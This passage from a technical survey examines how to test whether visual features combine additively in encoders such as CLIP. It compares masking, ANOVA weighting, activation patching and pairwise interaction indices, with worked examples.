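Every colour and every shape appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero if the features add. The test is noisier than an ordinary contrast because it combines eight averages instead of four. It also gives only one check for the whole grid, whereas a full four-by-four grid gives nine.

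### Unfamiliar combinations and unnatural formats

A composite can differ from the training data in its combination of features, its format, or both. A photograph of a blue banana has an unfamiliar combination of features in a natural format. A cut-out dog pasted onto a lawn has a familiar combination in an unnatural format, as does a street scene with a grey square over one of the cars. An elephant pasted into a kitchen is unusual in both respects, so either could cause a large interaction.

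An unnatural format is a flaw in the experiment that better pictures can fix. A well-made picture can still show an unfamiliar combination, which may be exactly what the researcher wants to study.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) obtained unfamiliar combinations in a natural format by selecting real photographs whose objects each appear in the training data but never all together. The test set depends on the training data, so a combination that is new for one CLIP model may appear in the training data of another.

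Synthetic pictures make it harder to separate the effect of an unfamiliar combination from the effect of an odd-looking picture. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled 200,000 pairs of concepts, generated pictures of them, and measured how well CLIP labelled the pictures. It also computed each pair's pointwise mutual information in LAION-400M, which is high when two concepts occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Accuracy rose with this measure, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. This is strong evidence that familiarity matters, but some of the gap may come from the pictures themselves if the image generator had also seen few examples of the rare pairs and drew them less well.

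### Whether failure on new combinations counts

People can reasonably disagree about what a large contrast on an unfamiliar combination refutes. One view is that it refutes additivity, because additive features are useful mainly for letting a network handle combinations absent from its training data. Uselis and colleagues proved a strong version of this. If the features add exactly, and the vectors for the different values are as independent as a shared baseline allows, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 cells. An encoder whose features add only in familiar cells would not offer this benefit.

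The opposing view is that the failure is not evidence about the features an encoder uses on ordinary data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on the data manifold, the part of input space where real data lie. If the features for red and cube add in every kind of picture that people actually give the encoder, then additive features explain its successes and mistakes on those pictures, regardless of how it handles a melted apple.

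The two sides are defending different claims. One is that colour and shape add over the combinations in the training data, and the other is that they add over all combinations of the same values. The first can be true when the second is false. The first is enough for a tool that edits photographs of familiar objects, but a classifier that must recognise new combinations depends on the second. Researchers should specify which claim they are testing and report familiar and unfamiliar cells separately.

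Uselis and colleagues varied the fraction of combinations that a network saw in training and computed the additive share, R², over all combinations, including those it had not seen.

| Share of combinations in training | Reading each property with a linear probe | Additivity | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Low | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Starting to emerge | 60% to 80% |
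| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

They concluded that networks form additive features only when the training data contain many different combinations. The results fit this conclusion, but the R² pools trained and new cells. In the middle row, the features might already add well in the trained cells and badly in the new ones. Computing R² separately for the two groups would distinguish this from a general lack of additivity, at least when there are enough trained cells for several independent checks.

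### On-manifold and off-manifold explanations

Researchers who explain individual predictions have faced this problem for years, because many of their methods remove parts of an input and record how the output changes. The remaining parts form a coalition, and the method needs a value function, which assigns an output to each coalition. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares two families of value functions. Let x be the input, S the coalition and f the model.

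- An off-manifold rule keeps the parts in S and fills in the rest without regard to them, from a fixed baseline or from random other inputs. The result may be an input that never occurs.
- An on-manifold rule averages f over real inputs that share the parts in S, which is the conditional expectation E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose 40% of pictures show red cubes, 40% grey spheres, 10% red spheres and 10% grey cubes. The model outputs 1 for red and 0 for grey, so shape has no effect on it. For a picture of a red cube, the rules give these values:

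| Parts present | Off-manifold, filling from random pictures | On-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 1 | 1 |
| Shape only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **−0.3** |

The on-manifold rule produces an interaction that comes from the data rather than the model, because 80% of cubes are red and so shape helps predict colour. The off-manifold rule gives the right answer for this model, but only because the model behaves the same way on every cell.

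An adversary can exploit the off-manifold rule's reliance on strange inputs. Taufiq and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues both describe a 2020 study by Slack and others, who built models that, on real data, relied entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race. The models behaved differently on the artificial inputs that the explanation method used, so the explanation gave the attribute no credit. This deception works for the same reason that F and G are indistinguishable on natural pictures.

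On-manifold rules avoid most artificial inputs but are hard to compute. If no two real pictures share an identical patch, averaging over matching pictures leaves only the original, and every patch gets the same importance. Sampling plausible completions can take 10 to 100 model runs for each coalition. Yeh and colleagues showed that adversaries can manipulate on-manifold explanations in regions with little data.

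One proposal is to multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues objected that this explains the product rather than the model. In their counterexample, x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables and f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x₁, so x₁ gets no credit even though it is the only variable f uses.

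Taufiq and colleagues instead fill in the missing parts without regard to the others, then discard any result that falls outside the data manifold. Discarding inputs can also create an interaction. Suppose red cubes never occur, the other three cells are equally common, and the output again depends only on colour. For a grey cube, the value is 1/3 with neither part present and 0 for every other coalition, including shape alone, because every cube is grey. The contrast is therefore 1/3 even though the model ignores shape, and no method of filling in the absent parts can supply the missing information about a combination that never occurs.

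### Missing patches in pictures

For image models, the artificial inputs are often pictures with patches covered up. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) showed that the covering itself can affect the prediction, especially in convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so a researcher has to paint over a patch rather than leave it out. In one of the paper's examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a convolutional network labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle when scattered black patches covered parts of the image. If two patches together look more like a crossword than either does alone, they will appear to interact even if the network treats the flatworm's parts additively.

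With a vision transformer, the researcher can instead delete the tokens of the missing patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this largely avoided the problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples in which transformers labelled pictures correctly after tokens were deleted, while the convolutional network ResNet-50 mislabelled the masked versions. Deletion is better than masking, but an incomplete set of tokens is still unusual input for an encoder trained only on complete pictures, and a correct label doesn't show that the activation is natural.

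The choice of filling makes a large difference. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used ratios to measure how much of the original effects remained after masking and how much the mask added, with lower ratios being better.

| Filling | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
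| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Sampled to fit the rest of the picture | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Average values were the best of the three simple fillings on digits and the worst on photographs, so there is no safe default. The learned filling did best on both, but it is a poor choice for testing additivity because it is chosen to simplify the pattern of interactions, which would make features look more additive than they do with other fillings.

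Ren and colleagues also showed how the baseline changes the size of a real interaction. Suppose the output is w(p − 2)(q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4. The contrast is w if the baseline for absent features is p = 2 and q = 3, but 6w if it is p = 1 and q = 1. If a function is additive over all values, including those of the mask, the contrast is zero for every baseline. So if different baselines give different contrasts, there is an interaction somewhere, though it may come from the mask values.

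### Weighting by the data

Another remedy is to give each cell a weight equal to its frequency in the data. Giles Hooker developed this into a generalised functional ANOVA in 2007. As Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, explain, it has the same terms as the ordinary version, but each interaction must be orthogonal, under the weights, to every function of fewer of its own factors. With colour and shape, this amounts to a weighted regression. The researcher chooses a mean m, colour effects a and shape effects b to minimise the sum over cells of

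p(colour, shape) × |f(colour, shape) − m − a(colour) − b(shape)|²,

where p is the cell's frequency. The interaction is whatever the regression leaves over.

When colour and shape are correlated, simple averaging no longer gives this answer. Suppose that in the data with 40% red cubes, 40% grey spheres and 10% in each of the other cells, the output is additive, with 1 for red plus 1 for a cube. The overall mean is 1. Red objects average 1.8 because most of them are cubes, so averaging gives red an effect of 0.8, and cube gets the same. The predicted output for the red cube is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, but its actual output is 2, which leaves a false interaction of −0.6. The weighted regression correctly finds effects of 0.5 for red and 0.5 for cube, with no interaction.

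Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derived the general form of this error for two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. For the function β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, averaging produces a false interaction of −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂.

Even the correct regression can't cleanly divide the variance between colour and shape. In the example, the output has a variance of 0.8. The colour and shape effects each have a variance of 0.25, and the other 0.3 comes from the correlation between them, so it can't be assigned to either factor alone. If the correlation term is negative, a factor's share of the variance can be negative. The additive share is still well defined with two factors, because the interaction is orthogonal to the whole additive fit, but with three, the interaction of colour and shape may correlate with the effect of position, so the separate variances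 no longer add up to the total.

Weighting also makes interactions in rare cells nearly disappear. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives a formula for factors with separate levels that is based on dividing by how often each combination occurs. In a two-by-two grid with cell frequencies p₁ to p₄ and a contrast of length K, the interaction contributes

K² / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄)

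to the variance. For encoder Q, K is 2. If the four cells are equally common, the contribution is 0.25 and the additive share is 0.80. If red cubes make up 0.1% of the data and the other cells 33.3% each, the contribution falls to 0.004 and the additive share rises to 0.99. The encoder and its contrast are the same in both cases.

If one of the four combinations never occurs, the interaction is undefined. A baseline, a shift for red and a shift for cube fit any three cells perfectly, so every encoder would appear additive. Owen and Prieur call such a gap a hole, and their simplest example has these same three cells. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proved that the decomposition is unique under conditions that rule out holes. These conditions require every combination to occur at least some fixed fraction as often as it would if the factors were independent.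 The formula for separate levels also works on grids with missing cells, but it describes only the cells that occur. Weighting by frequency therefore suits the narrower claim about ordinary data but can't test the wider claim about new combinations.

### Activations that no picture produces

Researchers can also make composites inside the network. For example, they can show the model a picture of a grey cube and edit the resulting activation to represent a red one, by adding the average difference between activations for red and grey objects. The edited activation may be unlike any that a picture produces, even though the original picture is ordinary.

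Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three kinds of edit in language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search learns a rotation that places different variables in different coordinates, then copies one variable's coordinates from one input's activation into another's.

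They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match another set. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. They stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods' findings.

There is a geometric reason to expect the problem. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates is guaranteed to give a natural activation only if the set of natural activations contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. This is the same condition as a grid having no empty cells, applied to activations instead of pictures.

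A worked example in the same study shows how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four natural activations. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, while the others in its layer output zero. The network changes its answer to class A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that outputs zero on natural data.

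An unnatural value in a direction that later layers ignore can't change the output, although it can still affect a claim about the activation itself. While learning the rotation, Grant and colleagues penalized edited activations that were far from natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without making the edits less accurate. On simulated data, the distance was 0.032 for a rotation learned only from whether the edits gave the right answer, and 0.007 for one learned only from a version of the penalty. Both rotations changed the answer as intended more than 99% of the time. Grant and colleagues warn that a silent unit may have switched on even when the distance is small.

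In a test of addition, the choice of natural activations to compare against matters. If colour and shape add, the average activation for grey cubes plus the red vector equals the average activation for real red cubes. Any distance between the two is the size of the interaction, not a side effect of editing. Distance from natural activations of all kinds better measures how unusual the edited activation is, but an interaction can affect that distance too.

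Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, studied combined activations in image models by turning them back into pictures. They trained an image generator to produce natural-looking pictures whose feature maps (grids of activations, one for each region of the picture) match a given one. They then mixed the maps of two photographs in various proportions. The generated picture's map usually matched the requested map least well when the mixture was equal, which they took as a sign that averaging feature maps is "in general not a well-defined operation". Combining a foreground object from one photograph with the background of another worked reasonably well.

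This is weak evidence against addition. An equal mixture, like a transparent blend, contains each photograph's features at half strength, and additivity does not imply that any natural picture has features at those strengths. The generator had also learned only from the maps of real photographs, so it may have handled mixtures badly even if features add. A closer test would give the generator the map of a red sphere plus that of a grey cube minus that of a grey sphere, which should correspond to a real red cube if the features add.

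### A procedure for separating the causes

A researcher who finds a large contrast can use four checks to find out whether strange inputs are responsible.

Researchers can first measure how far each composite's activation is from natural ones. Grant and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is to find the composite's nearest neighbours among the activations of real photographs, fit a flat surface through them and measure the composite's distance from that surface. Dividing this distance by the typical distance for photographs left out of the reference set gives a score of about 1 for an ordinary picture. Repeating the measurement at an earlier layer is useful because an odd picture may have an ordinary activation at a late layer.

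Discarding every composite with a high score would be a mistake. If the reference photographs contain no red cubes, the third number is zero for all of them in both P and Q. P's red cube, (1, 1, 0), therefore lies in the same plane as the natural activations, while Q's, (1, 1, 2), lies far from it. A strict cut-off would keep the additive encoder's red cube and reject the other, which would guarantee that the test passes.

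The second check varies the strength of the mixture. In the example from Grant and colleagues, the edit has no effect until the researcher adds more than two thirds of the difference vector, because the silent unit stays off below that point. By contrast, an interaction that behaves like a product grows smoothly, and halving both parts cuts it to a quarter. Thresholds also occur on natural data, so a sudden jump is suspicious mainly if the activation leaves the natural range at the same point. For pictures, it is best to vary a property with natural intermediate values, such as the saturation of a red cube rather than its transparency, since a half-transparent cube is not an ordinary object.

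The third check repeats the experiment with other formats, such as photographs, rendered scenes, and collages with hard and soft edges. All four cells of a contrast should use the same format. In a collage, the cell with neither object should contain pasted pieces of plain background, so that any constant effect of pasting cancels out.

The last check crosses two factors, whether the pair of objects is familiar and whether the image is a natural photograph or a collage. Suppose the researcher picks a cow, a fence, a sofa and a lamp, and confirms from counts in the training data that cows often appear with fences and sofas with lamps, but cows almost never appear with lamps or sofas with fences. Every object occurs once in a familiar pair and once in an unfamiliar pair, so differences between the objects balance out. The researcher photographs each pair, each object alone and the empty scene,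 then makes a collage version of each picture.

The results below are invented. We report the contrast as its length divided by the average shift from adding a single object, after correcting for noise.

| Combination | Format | Distance score | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Photograph | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar | Photograph | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Familiar | Collage | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar | Collage | 2.0 | 0.55 |

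Pasting raises the contrast by 0.28 for familiar pairs and 0.29 for unfamiliar ones, while unfamiliarity raises it by only 0.06 in photographs and 0.07 in collages. A researcher who tested only unfamiliar collages would report a contrast of 0.55, about twice the figure for the same combinations in photographs. If softening the edges lowered the distance score to 1.3 and the contrast for familiar pairs to 0.28, the hard edges would be the likely cause.

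Now suppose the contrasts, in the same order, were 0.20, 0.60, 0.24 and 0.65. The format would hardly matter, and the encoder would combine familiar pairs almost additively but not unfamiliar ones. That would support the claim about ordinary data and count against the claim about new combinations. Four objects are too few for either conclusion, since cows and lamps may differ from other unfamiliar pairs in ways unrelated to familiarity. The researcher should repeat the design with several dozen sets of objects and base the confidence intervals on the variation between sets.

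## Interaction indices for image patches and words

A researcher might want to explain a model's score for one particular input. For example, CLIP might give a high score to a photograph of a dog beside a lamp and its caption, and the researcher might ask whether the patch showing the dog and the word "dog" raise that score more together than separately. A designed grid doesn't suit this question, because swapping the dog for other animals would give different photographs. The researcher can instead cover some patches, hide some words and run the model again. An interaction index summarises many of these runs as one number for each pair of parts.

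A factorial grid is still better than an interaction index for studying how a model combines red and cube in general. An index describes only the input it was computed on, and a patch is a region of the image rather than a feature, so it may contain half a dog's head and some lawn.

### From one contrast to an index

Suppose the input has n parts, and let v(T) be the model's output when only the parts in the coalition T are present. For two parts i and j outside T, the second difference is

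Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T + i + j) − v(T + i) − v(T + j) + v(T).

The second difference is the interaction contrast with the other parts in a context T present in all four cells. Each pair among n parts has 2ⁿ⁻² possible contexts, and the second difference can vary among them. If the parts add, it is zero in every context.

The Möbius coefficient of a pair, also called the Harsanyi dividend, is the second difference with nothing else present. For a set S of any size, the coefficient is

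m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over all subsets L of S.

The output for any coalition is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the example of a face classifier whose parts are the eyes, nose and mouth. The coefficient for all three is the part of the score that disappears if any one of them is covered. They warn that this sum could be "just a mathematical transformation", since it holds for every function, as functional ANOVA does. Whether a few coefficients account for most of the output must be tested empirically. In the networks they trained, only about 20 to 80 coefficients per input were larger than 5% of the largest one.

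The other common indices average the second difference over contexts. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas for these indices. For pairs, the contexts in every index can be generated by choosing a probability p and then keeping each of the other parts with that probability. The indices differ only in how p is chosen.

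| Index | Weight of a context with t other parts | Choice of p |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1 if t = 0, otherwise 0 | Always 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 / [n · C(n−1, t)] | Random, with density 2(1 − p), so usually small |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² | Always ½ |
| Faith-Shap | 6(t+1)!(n−t−1)! / (n+1)! | Random, with density 6p(1 − p), so usually near ½ |
| Shapley | 1 / [(n−1) · C(n−2, t)] | Random, with all values equally likely |

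C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The rows for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap apply when the analysis includes no interactions larger than pairs.

The Banzhaf index gives every context the same weight, so with many parts, nearly all the weight falls on contexts that contain about half the parts. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight. The Shapley-Taylor index is equivalent to putting all the parts in random order and using the parts that come before both members of the pair as the context.

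Faith-Shap uses a regression to approximate v by a constant, a term for each part and a term for each pair, with an exact fit when all parts are present and when none are. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) proved in *Faith-Shap* that only one index from a regression of this kind satisfies four conditions. The index must be linear in v, treat interchangeable parts alike, give no interactions to a part that always adds a fixed amount, and have terms that sum to the total change in output.

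### Four parts that work only together

Suppose the output is 1 if all four parts of an input are present and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the second difference is 1 when the other two parts are both present and 0 otherwise. Each index for the pair therefore equals the weight it gives to the case where both other parts are present.

| Index | Weight on 0, 1 and 2 other parts | Value for each pair |
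|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10, 4/10, 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second difference in the full context | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

All six values are correct, but they measure different things about the same model, so a reader can't compare an interaction of 0.25 in one study with 0.33 in another without knowing which index each used. The gap between indices grows with the number of parts. If ten parts have an effect only when all ten are present, the Shapley value for a pair is 1/9 and the Banzhaf value is 1/256.

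Even the sign can depend on the index. Suppose the output also falls by 0.3 whenever the first two parts are both present. Their second difference is now −0.3 in the smaller contexts and 0.7 in the full one. The Shapley index is about +0.03, which would suggest that the two parts reinforce each other. The Banzhaf index is −0.05, which would suggest that they interfere. Faith-Shap is exactly 0, which would suggest that they add, although they don't add in any context.

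The average second difference for several context sizes is therefore worth reporting alongside the index. The full context is especially useful because it takes only four runs per pair and never hides more than two parts, so it is the least exposed to damage from masking.

### The same choice in functional ANOVA

Each part can be treated as a factor with two levels, present and masked, so the 2ⁿ coalitions are the cells of a grid. If all cells have equal weight, functional ANOVA averages a pair's contrast over all contexts, which gives the Banzhaf index. The pair's interaction term in each cell is plus or minus a quarter of this index, as in a two-by-two grid.

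Keeping each part with some other fixed probability p gives the weighted Banzhaf index. The interaction term is (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p) times the index, where xᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is masked. The terms are still orthogonal because the parts are drawn independently. The Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices use one random p for all the other parts at once, so the presence of one part makes the others more likely to be present. The terms are therefore no longer orthogonal, as happens when colour and shape are correlated in a dataset.

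Choosing an index therefore means choosing a distribution over coalitions, and the additive share also depends on that distribution. In the four-part example, the main effects explain 27% of the variance when p is 0.5 and 85% when p is 0.9. The share rises even though the model is the same, because at p = 0.9 most coalitions are missing one part or none, and a sum of separate effects fits those coalitions well.

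### Whole pictures and whole texts

An analysis can also treat the whole picture as one factor and the whole text as the other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, did this to find out whether classifiers that take both a picture and a text really combine them. Their method, the empirical multimodally-additive projection, replaces the model's output f for picture a and text b with

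(average of f for a over all texts) + (average of f for b over all pictures) − (average of f over all pairs).

The additive version of a model is its functional ANOVA decomposition with the interaction between image and text removed. Its averages cover all N² pairings of an image with a text in a dataset of N examples. If the additive version is as accurate as the original model, the model didn't need interactions to reach that accuracy.

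Suppose a model detects sarcasm by checking whether "lovely weather" appears with an image of a storm, or "awful weather" with an image of a sunny beach. It outputs 1 for these two mismatched pairs and 0 for the two matched pairs. The average output is 0.5 for each phrase and each image, so the additive version outputs 0.5 for every pair and its accuracy falls to chance.

Hessel and Lee found that complex models sometimes beat a linear baseline, but usually not because they used interactions between picture and text. They recommended reporting the accuracy of a model's additive version alongside that of models given only the picture or only the text. Their finding was about the accuracy of classifiers available in 2020. As with the ideal words of Trager and colleagues, an additive approximation can leave the chosen label unchanged even when the interactions are large.

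The finding can't apply to matching pictures with captions, the task CLIP learns. If CLIP's score were a number for the picture plus a number for the caption, the same caption would rank first for every picture, so any model that retrieves the right captions must have interactions in its score. Later work has therefore mostly focused on which patches interact with which words.

### CLIP's score is a product

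CLIP computes its score by multiplying the picture's embedding and the caption's embedding number by number and adding up the results. Let g be the picture's embedding and h the caption's. The second difference for a patch and a word is then

(change in g when the patch appears) · (change in h when the word appears).

The interaction is zero only if one of the changes is zero or the two are perpendicular. Interaction between picture and text is therefore built into the score, even if both encoders add their features perfectly.

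For example, suppose the picture's embedding is (1, 0, 0), plus (0, 1, 0) if the dog patch is present, plus (0, 0, 1) if the lamp patch is present. The caption's embedding follows the same rule for the words "dog" and "lamp". Both encoders are exactly additive. The table gives second differences in the dot product of the two embeddings, before and after rescaling both to length 1, as CLIP does.

| Pair | Other parts present | Dot product | After rescaling |
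|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch and "dog" | None | 1 | 0.59 |
| Dog patch and "dog" | Lamp patch and "lamp" | 1 | 0.37 |
| Dog patch and lamp patch | Both words | 0 | −0.06 |

In the dot product, the dog patch interacts with its word but not with the other patch. This interaction is the same in every context, so every index assigns it a value of 1. Rescaling makes the interaction depend on the context and adds a small interaction between the two patches.

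*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the contrast for the whole image and the whole caption, using a black image and a row of padding tokens as the "absent" versions. It divides this contrast among pairs of patches and words by adding up gradients along straight lines from the absent versions to the real ones. The pieces add up to the contrast, apart from a small numerical error.

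Moeller and colleagues tested the method on photographs from the COCO dataset, in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For OpenAI's CLIP, the patch with the highest value for an object's name was inside that object's box 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the best rival method. Values between an object and its own name were positive in 97% of cases. Values between an object and the name of a different object in the same picture were negative in 66% of cases, so CLIP often lowers its score for a mismatch. One limitation is that they applied the method to a late layer of each encoder, where the vector for a patch already contains information from other patches.

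### Three methods compared

Three recent methods mask parts of the input to compute interaction indices for pairs of them. Wang and Wang (2025) applied *MultiSHAP* to CLIP and to models that answer questions about pictures. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) presents FIxLIP, a method for encoders such as CLIP. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, estimates many kinds of interaction index from fewer runs of the model.

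| | MultiSHAP | FIxLIP | ProxySHAP on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches | Set to zero | Set to zero after colour normalisation | As in FIxLIP |
| Hidden words | Replaced by a mask token | Ignored by the encoder's attention | As in FIxLIP |
| Index | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, also Shapley | Banzhaf, from a regression on pairs |
| Runs per input | About 128 × patches × words | About 2.1 million scores, or 131,000 for Shapley | 1,000 to 100,000 |
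| Tests of faithfulness | None reported | Rank correlation, insertion and deletion, pointing game | Insertion and deletion, R² |

### MultiSHAP

With 49 patches and a ten-word caption, MultiSHAP needs roughly 63,000 runs. Wang and Wang summarise the results for each input with the synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. The ratio averaged 0.52 on both datasets of questions about pictures, 0.56 for CLIP on COCO and 0.54 for CLIP on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs.

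These numbers are hard to interpret because pure noise, with as many positive values as negative ones, would give about 0.5. The ratio also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in the examples. It was 0.41 when the model correctly answered that two dogs were not both white, and 0.62 when it gave the wrong colour for a bottle top. In a medical dataset, the ratio averaged 0.61 for a syndrome with very distinctive facial features and 0.54 for one with less distinctive features. This order is consistent with the ratio tracking how useful the face is, but three syndromes are too few to establish this link.

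It is also unclear which index MultiSHAP estimates. The formula is the Shapley index with all its weights halved, which doesn't affect the ratio. But the published algorithm draws coalitions uniformly from all subsets, which gives the Banzhaf index. With 59 parts, a uniform draw almost always includes between 20 and 37 of the 57 parts outside the pair, whereas the Shapley index gives equal weight to every coalition size from 0 to 57. Wang and Wang also mention sampling by coalition size, so their code may differ from the published algorithm.

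### FIxLIP

FIxLIP fits a constant, a term for each part and a term for each pair of parts to the scores of randomly masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues chose the weighted Banzhaf index partly because raising p, the probability of keeping each part, makes the masked inputs more like real ones. They also chose it for speed. Because each part is kept independently, they can mask pictures and captions separately and then score every combination, so a thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions give a million scores from 2,000 encodings. This made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole computation about five times faster. They did not know whether the Shapley weights could be split between picture and text in this way.

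One test of faithfulness compares the fitted scores with CLIP's real scores on new random masks. FIxLIP ranked the masked inputs well, while methods that give each part a single importance value had rank correlations of about 0.5. The result depends on p, as the theory predicts. A fit with p = 0.7 worked better when up to half the input was hidden, and a fit with p = 0.3 worked better when more was hidden.

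For each number of parts, the insertion and deletion test uses the fit to choose the coalitions with the highest and lowest predicted scores. It then runs CLIP on both and measures the gap between their scores. FIxLIP beat the methods without interaction terms. It also beat the method of Moeller and colleagues, which has no terms for single parts or for pairs within the picture or within the caption.

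In the pointing game, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one picture and wrote a caption naming up to four of the objects shown. A method scores well if it assigns positive interactions between a word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative interactions between that word and the other photographs.

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one value per part) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
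| Shapley values (one value per part) | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Methods that assign one value to each part fail when the caption names several objects because they can't show which patch goes with which word. The pointing game is a weaker test of faithfulness than the other two because it rewards explanations that match what people expect. If CLIP confused a banana with a tractor, an accurate explanation would score lower for showing it.

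Larger encoders can produce too many pairs to fit them all. An image with 196 patches and a 30-word caption has 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues keep the 72 patches and words with the strongest individual effects and fit only the pairs among them. This can miss patches and words that matter only in combination.

### ProxySHAP

Even 72 parts form 2,556 pairs, and an ordinary regression can't estimate that many terms from 1,000 masked inputs. ProxySHAP first trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's score from which parts are present, then computes the chosen index exactly from the trees. An optional step estimates the index for the trees' prediction errors and adds it to the result.

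Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP was usually more accurate than earlier estimators, often by orders of magnitude, on problems that were small enough to compute the true index or had other exact methods available. The true index is not known for CLIP with 60 to 72 parts, so they used the insertion and deletion test on 200 captioned COCO photographs. ProxySHAP did better than both FIxLIP's regression and an earlier tree-based method for the same computing time. The correction step took about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

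When these results are used to test addition, an index of zero may only mean that the trees missed a small interaction, because they give a pair exactly zero unless both parts occur on the same path through a tree. Also, when Thies and colleagues calculate R², they divide the squared error by the sum of the squared scores without first subtracting the average score. If the scores averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 3, predicting 20 every time would give an R² of 0.98.

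### From the score back to the embeddings

An interaction between a patch and a word in CLIP's score is not evidence against addition in the embeddings, because the dot product of the two embeddings creates it. An interaction between two patches is more relevant. With the caption held fixed, it equals the dot product of the caption's embedding and the interaction contrast of the picture's embedding. It therefore measures the contrast only along the caption embedding's direction and can miss an interaction like encoder Q's. Rescaling alone can also create an interaction between patches, as it did for the dog and the lamp.

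The dot product before rescaling allows a better test. If both encoders add their parts, the second difference for a patch and a word is the same in every context, so all the indices in the first table are equal. If the indices differ by more than sampling error, at least one encoder doesn't add its parts under that kind of masking.

The most direct method omits the caption. Every index is a weighted average of second differences, which can be computed for vectors as easily as for scores. A researcher can mask patches of the image, record the embedding before rescaling, and compute the second difference for each pair of patches in every dimension of the embedding. Second-difference vectors from different contexts can cancel when averaged, so the researcher should also report their typical length. The same calculation works for features inside the network that the researcher switches on and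 off.

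## Testing whether features add in their effect on the output

To switch off a feature, a researcher subtracts its vector from the activation at one layer and runs the remaining layers on the result. Removing two features subtracts two vectors, so the interaction contrast at the edited layer is zero in any network, and any interaction in the output must come from the layers after the edit. Tests on composite pictures measure whether an activation is a sum of its parts, but here the researcher assumes that it is and measures whether the parts' effects on the output add.

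### How later layers create interactions

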